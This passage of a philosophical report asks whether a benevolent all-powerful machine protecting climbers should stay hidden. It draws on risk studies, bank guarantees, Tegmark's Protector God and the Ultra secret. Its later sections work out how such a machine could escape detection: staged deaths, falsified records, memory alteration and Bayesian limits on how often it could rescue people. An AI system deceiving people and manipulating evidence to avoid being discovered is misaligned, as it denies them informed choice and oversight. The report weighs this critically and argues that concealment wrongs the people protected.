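Rescue need not have that effect on skill. Sescon argues that the dilemma arises only when help replaces effort. In his example, a farming household that works four hours a day may cut back to two if it receives more food than it lacks. But if it has spare land and receives a tractor and training, it may work eight hours, because each hour now produces more. In data on Philippine households, he found that gifts and remittances from relatives generally replaced work, but went with more work among people who already worked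 hard.

A machine that catches falls could let a climber stop testing her holds. It could also let her repeat a hard move until she gets it right, which she couldn't do if the first failure would kill her. How skilful she becomes would then depend a good deal on whether she wants to climb well or only to get to the top.

### Belief in a protecting God

Nobody has run an experiment with an all-powerful machine, but many people already believe that an all-powerful protector looks after them. About 97% of people who believe in the God of the Bible say God has protected them, according to Nautilus' *Thinking About God May Encourage Risk-Taking*. If knowing about a protector makes people bolder, reminding them of God might do so too.

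Kupor, Laurin and Levav (2015), in *Anticipating divine protection?*, reported that seeing religious words made people more willing to take risks. In one of their experiments, 61 people recruited online made sentences out of scrambled words. For half of them, some of the word sets included a religious word such as "divine" or "spirit". Everyone then rated how likely they were to take each of forty risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.61 among people who had seen the religious words and 2.32 among the others, a difference of 0.57 standard deviations (d = 0.57). In a second experiment, 202 people each named a recreational risk they had been considering, and those who had seen religious words said they were more likely to take it in the next month (d = 0.32).

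To measure behaviour, the researchers also offered 136 people a 25-cent bonus to look at very bright colours, with a false warning that this might damage their eyes. Among people who had just read a paragraph about God, 95.5% accepted, compared with 84.3% of those who had read about something else. In an online advertising test, mentioning God increased clicks on an advertisement for skydiving and reduced clicks on one about learning to bribe. The researchers concluded that reminders of God encourage people to take risks that are not immoral by making those risks seem less dangerous. In a further experiment, people who had been thinking about God felt more negative towards God when a risk turned out badly. People may similarly resent any protector they rely on if it fails them.

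The results from the scrambled words did not replicate. Gervais, McKee and Malik repeated the first two experiments in 2020 with 1,104 people, after the original researchers approved the survey as a faithful copy. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* reports no significant effect in either one. The religious words went with slightly more risk taking in one experiment (d = 0.14) and slightly less in the other (d = −0.11), and belief in God made no difference. The new and original data combined were about eleven times more probable if the words had no effect than under a standard hypothesis that they had one (Bayes factor BF01 = 11.04). FORRT's *Anticipating Divine Protection?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists another failed attempt, from a 2023 collection of student projects by Boyce and colleagues. Gervais and his co-authors did not repeat the experiment with the bright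 colours or the one with the advertisements.

The method may have been at fault, because a person who rearranges the word "divine" in a sentence may not think about God's protection. Cindel White, Chloe Dean and Kristin Laurin, who was also an author of the original paper, published a more direct test in 2023. As Nautilus describes it, they asked 631 American Christians to write about a risk they had considered taking, and later asked how willing they would be to take it in the next three months. They told half the participants to think about God's influence over their lives before answering. White asked participants to guess what the experiment was about, and over 90% of the guesses had nothing to do with God or religion.

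The Christians who thought about God were more willing to take the risk (d = 0.28, 95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.44), according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Leap of Faith*. If answers followed a bell curve, a random person from the God group would report more willingness than a random person from the other group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The study was a registered report, so a journal reviewed its plan before the researchers knew the result, and they could not pick the analysis that looked best. In a pilot survey of 264 people, the Christians who most strongly expected God's protection were the most willing to take risks.

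This is decent evidence that thinking about a protector makes believers somewhat more willing to take a risk, but much weaker evidence about what they would do. Nobody followed the participants to see whether they went climbing or changed jobs, and people often don't do what they say they will. A believer who attempts a mountain because she trusts in God might also still test every hold on the way up, in which case the model's figure for careless falls would not apply to her. In a statement from York University (2023), White adds that the findings do not show whether religious people take more risks than non-religious people.

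The comparison with the machine is also loose. Most believers know of faithful people who died in accidents, so they must expect a chance of rescue well below 1. A machine that had visibly caught every falling climber for years would give people far more reason to rely on it. Knowing about the machine could therefore have a much larger effect than any found in these studies, but their results can't be used to estimate how much larger.

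### When a guarantee ends

Changes in conduct are easier to observe when money is at stake and records exist. German governments used to guarantee the debts of the country's public banks, so lenders would be repaid even if a bank failed. After private banks complained that this was an unfair subsidy, the European Commission and Germany agreed in July 2001 to end the guarantees. New debts taken on until July 2005 were still covered if they fell due by the end of 2015.

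Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2010), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, studied how the savings banks responded. These local public banks mostly take deposits and lend to households and small firms. The researchers compared the banks' business borrowers before and after the decision, using data from 1996 to 2006. The banks dropped their riskiest borrowers. The average borrower's score on a measure of financial health rose by 7.5%, the average loan shrank by 17.2%, and the remaining borrowers paid 0.46 percentage points more in interest although they were safer. The changes were larger at banks that had benefited more from the guarantee. They did not appear in a comparison group of banks that had never had a guarantee, whose borrowers became riskier during the German recession of 2002 and 2003.

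These results fit moral hazard, since the banks became more careful when they lost their protector. But the opposite happened at the Landesbanken, the large regional public banks, which Gropp and colleagues had left out. Fischer, Hainz and colleagues (2014) found in *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* that before July 2001 these banks lent to firms about as risky as other banks' customers. Afterwards they lent to riskier firms and charged them lower interest than other banks did. The shift was greatest at the Landesbanken that stood to lose most from the end of the guarantee.

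Both teams describe the same two opposing effects. A guarantee gives a bank's lenders little reason to watch what it does with their money, so ending it should bring more scrutiny and less risk. But a guarantee also makes a bank more valuable, because it can borrow cheaply for years to come. Without the guarantee, the bank has less to lose if it fails, so it may gamble more. Fischer and colleagues argue that the Landesbanken lost this future value at once, while the extra scrutiny was delayed because they could keep issuing guaranteed bonds for four years, which they did in large numbers.

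The delay cannot be the whole explanation, because the savings banks had the same four years. Unlike the Landesbanken, they relied mainly on deposits, which insurance still covered, and much less on the bond market, so they may have lost less future value. But that makes it harder to explain why they became so careful, since their depositors had no new reason to watch them. Gropp and colleagues point out that investors did demand higher yields on the savings banks' bonds after the announcement. The Landesbanken also remained large and state-owned, so their lenders could still expect a government rescue without a formal guarantee.

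Both effects have counterparts in the climber's case. Her friends may keep her careful by refusing to climb with her if she skips her checks, and they may stop refusing once the machine makes her mistakes harmless to her. A protector could also make her life longer and happier, which would give her more to lose. In the model, if death is a loss of 2,000 units instead of 1,000, she keeps taking care until r reaches 2/3 instead of 1/3. This second effect disappears when r is 1, because a fall can no longer kill her. The example of the banks gives good reason to expect protection to change conduct, but no reliable rule for predicting the direction of the change when protection is incomplete.

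### Fear without danger

People who know they are safe can still feel real fear. In *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals* (1872), Charles Darwin describes putting his face close to the thick glass in front of a puff adder at the London Zoo, determined not to move if it struck at him. When the snake struck, he jumped back a yard or two, even though he knew it could not reach him.

Being in danger, believing that one is in danger and feeling afraid are therefore different things. Darwin was afraid, but he was not in danger and did not believe he was. Someone asleep in a house filling with carbon monoxide is in danger but neither believes it nor feels afraid. Like Darwin, a climber with a known protector can still be frightened by the drop below her even though she knows it can't kill her.

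The philosopher Kendall Walton would question whether every such reaction is fear. In "Fearing Fictions" (1978), he imagines a man, Charles, watching a film in which a green slime heads for the camera. Charles's heart pounds and his muscles tense, but he does not believe the slime threatens him, and he stays in his seat. Walton concludes that Charles is not literally afraid and calls his state quasi-fear. If Walton is right, a climber who fully believes in her protector might also feel only quasi-fear, and the comparison with theatre would be fair.

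Unlike Charles, who has to imagine that the slime is coming for him, she is really hanging over a drop. She may also act on her fear by clinging to the rock or refusing to make the next move, much as Darwin jumped. If fear can be a response to how things look and feel, and not only to what a person believes, her fear is as real as anyone's.

Knowing that they are safe may even help people enjoy danger. Michael Apter, a British psychologist, argued in *The Dangerous Edge* (1992) that people experience the same strong arousal as anxiety or excitement, depending on whether they have a "protective frame", a feeling that the danger will not harm them. A tiger on the loose makes people anxious, an empty cage bores them, and a tiger in a cage excites them. The feeling of safety can come from equipment, other people, or confidence in one's own skill, and it can be mistaken. Alex Honnold could have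 had a protective frame even while climbing El Capitan without a rope.

On Apter's account, a known protector makes every danger like a caged tiger. Beginners who would have been too frightened to enjoy a cliff could find it thrilling. But the protector might make people feel so safe that they stop noticing the danger, and then the cliff would be as dull as an empty cage.

In *Glad to be sad, and other examples of benign masochism*, Rozin and colleagues (2013) use "benign masochism" to mean the enjoyment of experiences that the body wrongly treats as a threat, such as the burn of chilli peppers or the drop of a roller coaster. They suggest that part of the pleasure comes from realising that the body has been fooled and that there is no real danger. People must know they are safe to feel this kind of pleasure, so a hidden protector could not provide it.

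Andersen and colleagues (2020) observed this sort of fear in *Playing With Fear*, a study at a haunted house in Denmark. They fitted 110 visitors with heart-rate monitors, filmed them at the most frightening points and asked them how scared they had been and how much they had enjoyed it. Many were frightened even though they had bought tickets to an attraction where they could expect to come to no harm. Visitors enjoyed it most when they reported moderate fear, and less when they reported very little or a great deal. Larger swings in heart rate went with more fear. Enjoyment also peaked at moderate levels of small, rapid fluctuations in heart rate.

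The haunted house is a good counterexample to the idea that known safety abolishes fear, but it is weak evidence about a lifetime under a protector. The visitors had chosen to be scared briefly by actors whose job was to surprise them, and Andersen and colleagues did not compare them with people in real danger. Fear also tends to fade when people repeatedly face the same threat and nothing bad happens, an effect therapists use to treat phobias. A climber whom the machine has caught twenty times may feel no fear on the twenty-first fall, though she might still be afraid of a new and higher cliff, or of failing in front of her friends.

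The distinction between fear and belief also matters for Hick's claim that courage would have no point in a world without real dangers. A passenger who is terrified of flying needs self-command to board a plane, even if he accepts the statistics on its safety. A frightened climber needs the same self-command to let go of a good hold and reach for a poor one, whether or not a machine is ready to rescue her. But with the machine there, she cannot knowingly stake her life on the move or give up her safety to save a friend, because everyone knows that neither of them will die.

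So premise 3 is right that people who know about a perfect protector can only play at risking their lives. Their fear can still be real, and they can still have other things to lose. Many people, like the visitors to the haunted house, may want to be both frightened and safe. Others want to believe, when they look down, that a mistake would kill them. If they know a protector is there, they can believe this only if it really will let them fall, so a protector that intends to catch them would have to hide.

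## How a hidden protector could stay hidden, and what would give it away

*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) describes a superintelligence that hides for a similar reason. This Protector God knows and can do almost everything, and it wants people to be happy. It intervenes only in ways that leave them feeling in control of their own lives, so that their lives seem to have meaning and purpose.

The hidden protector is a machine that watches everything people do and nudges events in ways nobody notices. If it had existed in the 1930s, it might have given Hitler a fatal stroke once it understood his intentions. It could stop an accidental nuclear war and make it look like luck, or give someone the idea for a useful invention while they sleep. Tegmark suggests that such a machine might begin in the open and later erase people's knowledge of it, and that hiding would get easier as its technology improved.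 He says only that many people doubt the machine exists, so it need not hide perfectly. Most climbers on the cliff would expect no rescue, but a few who believe in the machine might count on one.

Tegmark's Benevolent Dictator rules openly. It has abolished poverty and can cure any disease, and everyone wears a bracelet through which it can watch, sedate, punish or kill them. It has divided the Earth into sectors with different ways of life, including a traditional one where people live off the land without fearing famine. Tegmark expects many of its subjects to find their lives pleasant and meaningless. They can still go rock climbing, but everyone knows there is "no true challenge, merely entertainment". This is close to premise 3, but the Dictator also governs people, while a known protector that rescued people and otherwise left them alone would not need the bracelets. Some of the emptiness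 may come from being governed.

Tegmark thinks many people would like the Protector God because it resembles the God they already believe in or hope for. Some religious people might object that it was trying to outdo their God in goodness, or interfering with a plan in which humans do good by their own choice. Staying hidden also has two practical drawbacks. The Protector God lets some preventable suffering happen, because stopping all of it would make its existence too obvious. It also cannot hand over technology that people could not have reinvented from its hints, so they may die of diseases that it knows how to cure. The Dictator's subjects face neither problem, and neither would people under the "AI Nanny" that Ben Goertzel proposes in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*. The Nanny, a mildly superhuman machine with surveillance powers, would delay or prevent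 the creation of superintelligence. Tegmark considers his Protector God similar to the Nanny, except that the Protector God hides.

### Counting the survivors

Tegmark does not estimate how much suffering the Protector God would have to allow. The calculation below is original to this report, and its numbers are made up for illustration.

Suppose everyone knows that a certain fall, without help, kills one person in ten. Someone thinks there is about one chance in a million that a hidden protector catches everyone who would have died, so she starts with odds of 1 to 1,000,000. By Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies these odds by its probability if the protector exists, divided by its probability if it doesn't. A faller is certain to survive if the protector exists and has a 0.9 chance if it doesn't, so each survivor multiplies the odds by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. One survivor hardly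 matters. After n survivors in a row, though, the odds have grown by (1/0.9)ⁿ, and they become even when

(1/0.9)ⁿ = 1,000,000

n = ln(1,000,000) / ln(1/0.9) = 13.82 / 0.1054 ≈ 131.1.

After 132 survivors, it is therefore more likely than not that the protector exists. After 263, the odds are a million to one in its favour. On the cliff from the earlier sections, where 2% of climbs would end in death without a protector, the odds become even after 684 survived climbs.

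The protector can slow this down by saving only half of those who would have died, so that the fall kills 5% of people instead of 10%. Each survivor then multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and each death halves them. Logarithms turn these multiplications into additions. If the protector is real, the average change in the logarithm of the odds per fall is

0.95 × ln(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.10) = 0.0514 − 0.0347 = 0.0167.

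It takes about 830 falls on average (13.82 / 0.0167) to raise the odds from one in a million to even. About 41 people die in those falls, compared with 83 without help. The table gives the same calculation for protectors that save even fewer people.

| Share of doomed fallers saved | Deaths per 1,000 falls | Average number of falls before the odds are even |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 132 |
| One in 2 | 50 | 830 |
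| One in 10 | 90 | 24,000 |
| One in 100 | 99 | 2.5 million |

A large population soon reaches these numbers. If a thousand people a day have a fall of this kind, a protector that saves half of those who would otherwise die is at risk of detection before the first day is over. One that saves a tenth stays hidden for less than a month, and one that saves one in a hundred for only about seven years. In that time, 250,000 people would have died without help, and the protector would have saved about 2,500 of them. Where people know the natural death rate and keep good records, a protector that wants to stay hidden can rescue hardly anyone.

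### When a fall seems harmless

These odds compare the protector with only one other explanation, that nobody helps and the fall kills one person in ten. Someone who hears of 132 survivors in a row is more likely to suspect that the one-in-ten figure was wrong. Suppose she starts by giving one chance in a thousand to the idea that the fall is harmless. Everyone would survive a harmless fall too, so each survival supports both explanations equally. However many people survive, she will still think a harmless fall a thousand times more likely than a hidden protector.

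To rule out the possibility that the fall from the cliff is harmless, an observer would need evidence the protector hadn't interfered with. Engineers could drop dummies with bones as brittle as human ones to see whether they break, or shepherds might notice that the cliff kills sheep but never people. But the protector could cushion the dummies and the sheep too. Then nobody would discover it, but everyone would have good reason to think the fall was safe.

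If people never knew the true rate, they wouldn't even need the dummies, because they would see that nobody dies. If a fall killed one person in a hundred, 300 people in a row would survive it only about 5% of the time, so after 300 falls without a death people could be fairly sure that it was less deadly than that. After 3,000, they could be fairly sure that it killed fewer than one in a thousand, and they might start letting their children play near the edge.

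In the table of arrangements in the first section, a climber with a hidden protector is assumed to believe she faces a 2% chance of death. She can go on believing this only while she knows little about what happens to other climbers. As she learns more, her estimate of p falls towards zero, and so does p(1 − q), the danger she believes she faces. Her expected chance of rescue, q, stays at zero because she never suspects a protector.

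The protector gains nothing by acting earlier. It could dry a wet hold before the climber reached it, or give her a cold on the morning of the climb, and there would be no visible miracle. But people would hear of fewer accidents and be less afraid of climbing. If the protector hides so that people keep believing a mistake might kill them, it has to let them see deaths, or at least hear of some.

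### Real deaths, staged deaths and false records

If people have never learned how deadly the fall is without help, the protector can choose the death rate they will learn. Suppose the fall would kill one person in ten without help, and the protector saves 99 of every 100 people who would have died. The fall then kills one person in a thousand, since 0.1 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.001. People who count the deaths will correctly believe that this is the danger they face, though they will be wrong about why it is so low. The protector no longer deceives anyone about the size of the danger, but it keeps their belief accurate by letting some people die whom it could have saved. It could also announce the policy, which would make it an open form of partial rescue with problems of its own.

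A protector must have some limit on what it will allow in order to stay hidden. In *Beyond the Reach of God*, Yudkowsky accepts that a benevolent power need not grant every request, but he thinks there must be some threshold of horror at which it would step in. He regards the idea of a God who never intervenes, however bad things get, as an attempt to protect a belief from any test. A threshold for stepping in could also reveal a hidden protector, since people might notice that disasters never exceed a certain size.

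The protector could instead save everyone and stage some of the deaths. It would catch a climber out of sight, leave a convincing body at the foot of the cliff and take her somewhere else. She couldn't go home, because her friends think she is dead and she now knows the protector exists. With a thousand falls a year and one in ten staged as a death, the protector would be keeping about 8,000 such people after eighty years, minus those who had died of old age. They might live very well, but their families would grieve as if the deaths were real, and the climber would have lost everyone she knew.

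A protector could invent the victims so that no family has to grieve, but climbers who compared notes would soon notice that nobody they knew ever died. Suppose that 1% of climbers are reported to die each year, and that each climber knows 150 others. If the deaths were real, a given climber would have about a 22% chance (0.99¹⁵⁰) of losing no acquaintance in a year. The chance that ten climbers with no acquaintances in common would all lose nobody that year is about three in ten million.

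False records have a similar weakness. Altered statistics could keep people afraid of a danger they never see, such as a rare side effect of a drug. They would do little to keep people afraid of a cliff at the edge of town after residents have watched forty people fall and walk away. The protector would also have to alter the insurers' accounts and the parish burial book, and anyone who compared those records with the graves might find a mismatch.

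Changing people's memories would remove most of these practical limits on hiding. Tegmark imagines his Gatekeeper using nanotechnology to erase what researchers remember of their progress towards a rival superintelligence. A machine that can do this could also make a town mourn a man who never lived. But changing memories would give the machine far more control over the climber's life than catching her would.

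A hidden protector could most easily keep people believing in dangers they know only second-hand by falsifying records. If people see a danger every week, a protector that doesn't alter their memories needs either real deaths or staged ones that hurt the bereaved just as much. Whether such concealment wrongs people is a separate question from whether it would work.

### The Enigma secret

Tegmark compares the Protector God's restraint to the film *The Imitation Game*. In it, Alan Turing and his fellow codebreakers at Bletchley Park learn of German submarine attacks in advance but act on only some of the warnings, to avoid revealing that they can read German messages. In reality, the Allies also had to protect this secret, and they did so in large part by giving the enemy something else to blame.

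"Ultra" was the British codename for what they learned from the enemy's more important ciphers, including those of the German Enigma machine. Hinsley (1992) writes in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* that Bletchley Park broke the naval Enigma at the beginning of June 1941, and the British used the decrypts to route convoys away from German submarines. The submarines had been sinking 282,000 tons of shipping a month, but averaged 120,000 in the second half of the year. Hinsley cites an estimate that routing convoys this way saved about 350 ships.

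When a convoy takes another route, the enemy finds an empty sea and can easily put it down to bad luck, but an attack needs more explaining. Before attacking supply ships in the Mediterranean, the Allies sent reconnaissance planes for the enemy to see, so that a pilot would seem to have spotted the ships. They also sent two or three flights to other areas so that their own crews wouldn't wonder why a single mission found the ships every time. On the cliff, the equivalent would be freak gusts of wind that helped nobody, so that such gusts didn't occur only under falling climbers. Once, when five ships left Naples and there was no time for a cover flight, the Allies sank all five and then radioed congratulations to a spy who did not exist.

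The Germans did notice something odd. Admiral Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, received reports of encounters that seemed impossible. In one, three submarines met at a tiny Caribbean island and a British destroyer promptly appeared. Dönitz had Enigma's security reviewed, and the reviewers cleared it. In an earlier inquiry, the head of naval intelligence, Erhard Maertens, had blamed suspicious losses on British radio direction-finding. Like the woman who decides that the one-in-ten figure must have been wrong, the Germans preferred an ordinary explanation to the extraordinary but true one.

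Disguise can also make help less useful. Ralph Bennett's *Ultra and Mediterranean Strategy 1941-1945* claims that commanders were first told Ultra came from an all-knowing agent, and that generals who distrusted agents therefore paid it little attention. Hinsley, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, disputes Bennett's wider claim that the authorities were slow to see how important Ultra was. Still, the worry about disguised advice seems sound. It would also apply to the inventor whom the Protector God advises in a dream, since she may well forget the dream.

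German bombers devastated Coventry on the night of 14 November 1940. The best-known story about protecting Ultra, that Churchill knew the target and sacrificed the city to keep the secret, is false. McIver (2002), in *Myth*, traces the story to three books, beginning with *The Ultra Secret* (1974) by F. W. Winterbotham, a former air force officer. Writing entirely from memory, Winterbotham recalled that the name Coventry had arrived in a decrypt at three that afternoon and that he had telephoned it to one of Churchill's secretaries.

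The evidence does not support him. Decrypts showed on 12 November that a major raid was coming but gave no clue to the target, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). Another article by the society (2013) reports that on the afternoon of the raid Churchill was on his way to the country when he read a secret despatch predicting an attack on London, and he turned back to wait for the bombers there. British intelligence identified Coventry only late that afternoon, from the radio beams that guided the bombers, and the countermeasures failed. The society has an obvious interest in Churchill's reputation, but people who worked in wartime intelligence, including the scientist R. V. Jones, also rejected the story. Hinsley finds no substance in claims that Ultra was of any value during the Blitz.

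Coventry is therefore not an example of a protector letting people die to keep its secret. Churchill's defenders can say that he didn't know the target and that the countermeasures failed, but an all-powerful protector couldn't use either defense.

The Ultra secret lasted almost thirty years after the war. In *The Historical Impact of Revealing The Ultra Secret*, Deutsch recalls the sensation when Winterbotham's book came out and finds it astonishing how little speculation had preceded it. This suggests that a protector could stay hidden for a long time, especially if it had no former staff who could reveal the secret. But the Allies only had to hide how they were succeeding, since both sides could see which ships arrived and which sank. A protector that wants people to stay afraid must also hide the fact that it is keeping them safe, and cover flights like the Allies' would only disguise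 how it does so.

### What only survivors can see

Stories of miraculous escapes would be poor evidence of a protector, because only people who escaped can tell them. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), a study of language models, describes survivorship bias as the mistake of looking only at those who made it through a selection process. It credits the first description to the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied damage to aircraft in the Second World War. The planes that came home could show only damage that a plane could survive. Likewise, a thousand climbers' stories of being saved by a ledge would not be surprising if ten thousand others fell and found no ledge.

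The same bias can make a protector appear where there isn't one. Suppose the fall kills ten people in a hundred, but nobody finds five of the bodies, so those falls go unrecorded. The register will then show five deaths in 95 falls, or 5.3%, close to the 5% it would show if a protector saved half of those who would have died. The calculation of discovery therefore works only if deaths are recorded as reliably as survivals.

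In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) consider events that could destroy the Earth, such as a collapse of empty space into a lower energy state. They argue that life's survival for nearly four billion years doesn't show that such events are very rare, because observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far. Even if a typical region of space were sterilised every 10,000 years, anyone alive to wonder about it would be on a planet that had escaped. By Bayes' rule, finding that her species has survived should not change an observer's odds that catastrophes are rare rather than common, since she was certain to find this in either case.

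*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) sets out the point with a model of a single catastrophe, such as a giant volcanic eruption. Let P be the chance that it happens and Q the chance that humans survive it. People who exist afterwards will find traces of it with probability

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this comes to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. If Q is zero, nobody will ever find a trace. People who judge the danger from their own past will therefore underestimate it, an error the paper calls anthropic overconfidence.

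Evidence that does not depend on our own survival avoids the bias. Tegmark and Bostrom point out that the other planets are still there after 4.6 billion years. For a collapse of space, which would arrive without warning, they use the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If such collapses were frequent, almost all civilisations would have arisen earlier than ours. They conclude with 99.9% confidence that natural catastrophes of this kind strike a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years. Their limit does not cover disasters that humans cause, such as the nuclear war that the Protector God might have prevented.

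People's survival may still be evidence about why they survived. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but he has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. People who lived through the Cold War are more like this prisoner than like the inhabitants of a lucky planet, because they were already alive when the danger began. A nuclear war would probably also have left some survivors, so people could have observed one. But this evidence supports the view that war was never very likely as much as it supports the existence of a protector.

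A protector that stopped only the disasters nobody would survive could therefore stay hidden much more easily than the machine on the cliff. It could save the species repeatedly without staging a single death, and the climber would be in as much danger as if the protector did not exist. If it also stopped disasters that would kill half of humanity, historians might eventually wonder why plagues and wars had never grown beyond a certain size.

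## Whether hiding the protector wrongs the people it protects

When a seven-year-old walks to school alone for the first time, her father may follow fifty yards behind, out of sight. She wrongly thinks nobody would help her if she stepped into the road. Few people would say that he has wronged her. According to Premise 4, a hidden protector does wrong the people it protects, so the machine must differ from the father in some way. He will follow her for only a week or two, and they can laugh about it when she is older, whereas the machine deceives adults for their whole lives and never intends to tell them.

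### Silence, misleading conduct and lies

On the usual definition, a person lies if she asserts something she believes is false so that someone else will believe it. She misleads if she creates a false impression in another way, and she can also keep quiet. A machine that catches climbers and never mentions it keeps quiet. If it makes the catch look like a gust of wind, it misleads them. If a climber asks whether anyone is there and it answers "no", it lies.

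The machine can hide a few rescues by staying silent if nobody looks into them. If people count the survivors, it also has to mislead them, unless it lets enough people die to keep the count normal. It never has to say anything false, because it can leave every question unanswered. Its engineers would find it harder to stay silent, since a journalist could ask them directly and a refusal to answer would be revealing.

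Keeping quiet is often innocent, but a doctor who knows a tumour is benign and lets the patient go on fearing cancer wrongs her. The machine's readiness to rescue the climber is just as important for her to know about, because it affects whether she climbs at all, what equipment she buys and whether she lets her son come along.

A machine that controls the evidence can't excuse itself by saying that it only misled people and never lied to them. Some people think misleading is more acceptable than lying. Kant told his students that a man may pack his bags so that others will think he is going on a journey, because he has declared nothing and they had no right to know his plans. One could add that the onlookers drew the conclusion themselves and might have been more careful. But the climber can reason as carefully as anyone could and still reach the false conclusion the machine intended. Jennifer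 Saul also argues, in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), that misleading is generally no better than lying.

### The case for secrecy

If the machine can hide without letting anyone die, hiding seems to benefit people a great deal. The climber still tests her holds, keeps her skills and comes home proud.

The climber still loses something when the protector is hidden. In the earlier model, she loses 10 units a climb by taking care, and she accepts this because she thinks it saves her 15. With a hidden protector it saves her nothing, if the only loss at stake is death. Over 200 climbs she loses 2,000 units guarding against a death that cannot happen, though she counts death itself as a loss of only 1,000. Concealment is good for her only if the skill and the pride are worth more to her than the trouble and the fear. They may well be for a keen climber, but they probably aren't for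 a man who hates heights and climbs only to reach his sheep.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick defended secrecy in general terms in *The Methods of Ethics*. As a utilitarian, he judged acts by how much happiness they produce, and he accepted that an act might be right if done in secret and wrong if done openly. Because this opinion could do harm if it spread, he concluded that utilitarians should keep it fairly secret too. Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. In *Secrecy in consequentialism*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010) defend Sidgwick. They argue that anyone who judges acts by their consequences has to allow for secret exceptions, and that this helps to explain why people should accept such a theory even if they disapprove of some of its implications. The paper's Polish version, *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica*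 (2013), opens with Sidgwick's division of society into enlightened utilitarians, who can live by subtle rules with exceptions, and everybody else.

A benevolent machine fits the role of Sidgwick's enlightened few better than any governor did. People distrust governors with secrets because governors make mistakes and look after themselves, and the machine might do neither. It would also have good reason to follow Sidgwick's advice to keep the doctrine quiet, because if philosophers argue in public that a kind protector would hide, climbers have more reason to suspect that one is hiding. In the earlier calculation, someone who saw a one-in-a-million chance that the protector existed needed 132 survivors in a row before she thought it more likely than not. If public arguments raised her starting estimate to one in a thousand, she would need only 66.

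Secrecy also makes the protector harder to trust if people later discover it. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan notes that Singer has come to recommend giving roughly 10% of income to charity, much less than he once thought morality required. Caplan suspects that Singer still believes in the higher figure but keeps quiet about it because it would put people off. Caplan is guessing at Singer's motives, but the worry behind the guess is sound. If people discovered a protector that approved of useful deceptions, they would have little reason to believe any promise it made to leave them alone.

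### The demand for publicity

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if it could succeed only while the principle behind it stayed secret. The machine seems to fail this test, because its principle is to catch everyone who falls while letting them think that nobody will catch them, and announcing this would defeat it. A surprise party would fail for the same reason, but Kant was thinking of plans that must stay secret because everyone would resist them, and few people would resist a surprise party. On this reading, the machine fails only if the climbers would object to what it is doing. Many would, though perhaps not all.

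John Rawls applied a similar condition to a society's basic institutions in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Everyone should be able to accept the principles that govern them, knowing that everyone else accepts them too. A machine that settles who lives and dies is surely a basic institution. Hooker (2010) considers the same requirement for moral rules in *Publicity in morality*, a reply to de Lazari-Radek and Singer. Such rules must be suitable for wide recognition and moral education, and people must be able to use them to justify their behaviour to one another.

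A defender of the machine could reply that Hooker's requirement concerns rules, and that a public rule can permit secret acts. Most people know that the police sometimes work undercover, and many approve, although they can't tell which customer in a bar is an officer. Perhaps people could also approve a rule that any future protector should hide. But undercover work can still succeed when the public knows about it because most customers are not officers. The machine is on every cliff, so once people think it probably exists, they know they are probably safe wherever they climb. The public could therefore endorse the rule only while believing that nobody was yet following it.

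In *Lying* (1978), Sissela Bok considers deception from the perspective of the deceived. She argues that anyone tempted to lie should first look for a truthful alternative, then ask whether reasonable people, including those who would be lied to, could accept the excuse. She is wary of lies told for someone else's good, such as a doctor's lie to a dying patient, partly because liars overestimate the good they do and overlook the damage to trust. A machine with excellent foresight might avoid these errors, which weakens that part of her case. But her demand for a truthful alternative would still require the machine to show, before hiding, that no open arrangement could give climbers what they want.

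In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky remarks that pretending not to help while helping anyway did not work too well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve. He grants that a superintelligence might deceive people more successfully, but he would still object that people want to steer their lives, not merely believe that they do. He compares this to wanting a love affair with another conscious being rather than with a puppet that only seems conscious.

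This is a good reply to anyone who thinks concealment gives the climber everything she wanted. It doesn't show that hiding the protector is worse than protecting her openly, since an open protector also stops her from influencing whether she survives. But if she knows about the protector, she can complain, bargain, move to a place the machine has agreed to leave alone, or stop spending 10 units a climb on care. Hiding the protector also takes away these choices, which is the best reason to think that hiding it wrongs her.

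### Soldiers who thought they would die

In the late 1950s, researchers working for the US Army made soldiers believe they were in danger when they were safe. *Human Psychophysiological Response to Stress* (Berkun, Bialek and Berry, 1959) describes what led them to do this. They wanted to know how fear affects performance in battle, and first tried making exercises as realistic as they could. Trainees crossed rope bridges about 60 feet up while explosions went off and live rounds passed overhead. Most said they found it exciting and enjoyable. In another trial, soldiers were harassed for three days and nights, with little sleep and cold rations, while a comparison group read and played cards. The card players tended to be more upset. The researchers concluded that soldiers generally trusted the Army not to expose them to real harm outside combat.

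The soldiers knew the Army was protecting them, and they treated the dangers of its exercises as a game, much as premise 3 predicts. To solve this, the researchers hid the protection by staging accidents, so that the exercise seemed to have gone wrong.

In one of these emergencies, a soldier sat alone in a canyon with a radio, reporting aircraft. After about 25 minutes he heard that artillery shells were landing in the wrong place, and a hidden demolitions expert began setting off TNT charges near him. His transmitter then seemed to fail. He was told that nobody knew his exact position and that a helicopter could find him only if he repaired the radio. The researchers could in fact hear everything he said, and the repair was a disguised test with hidden timers.

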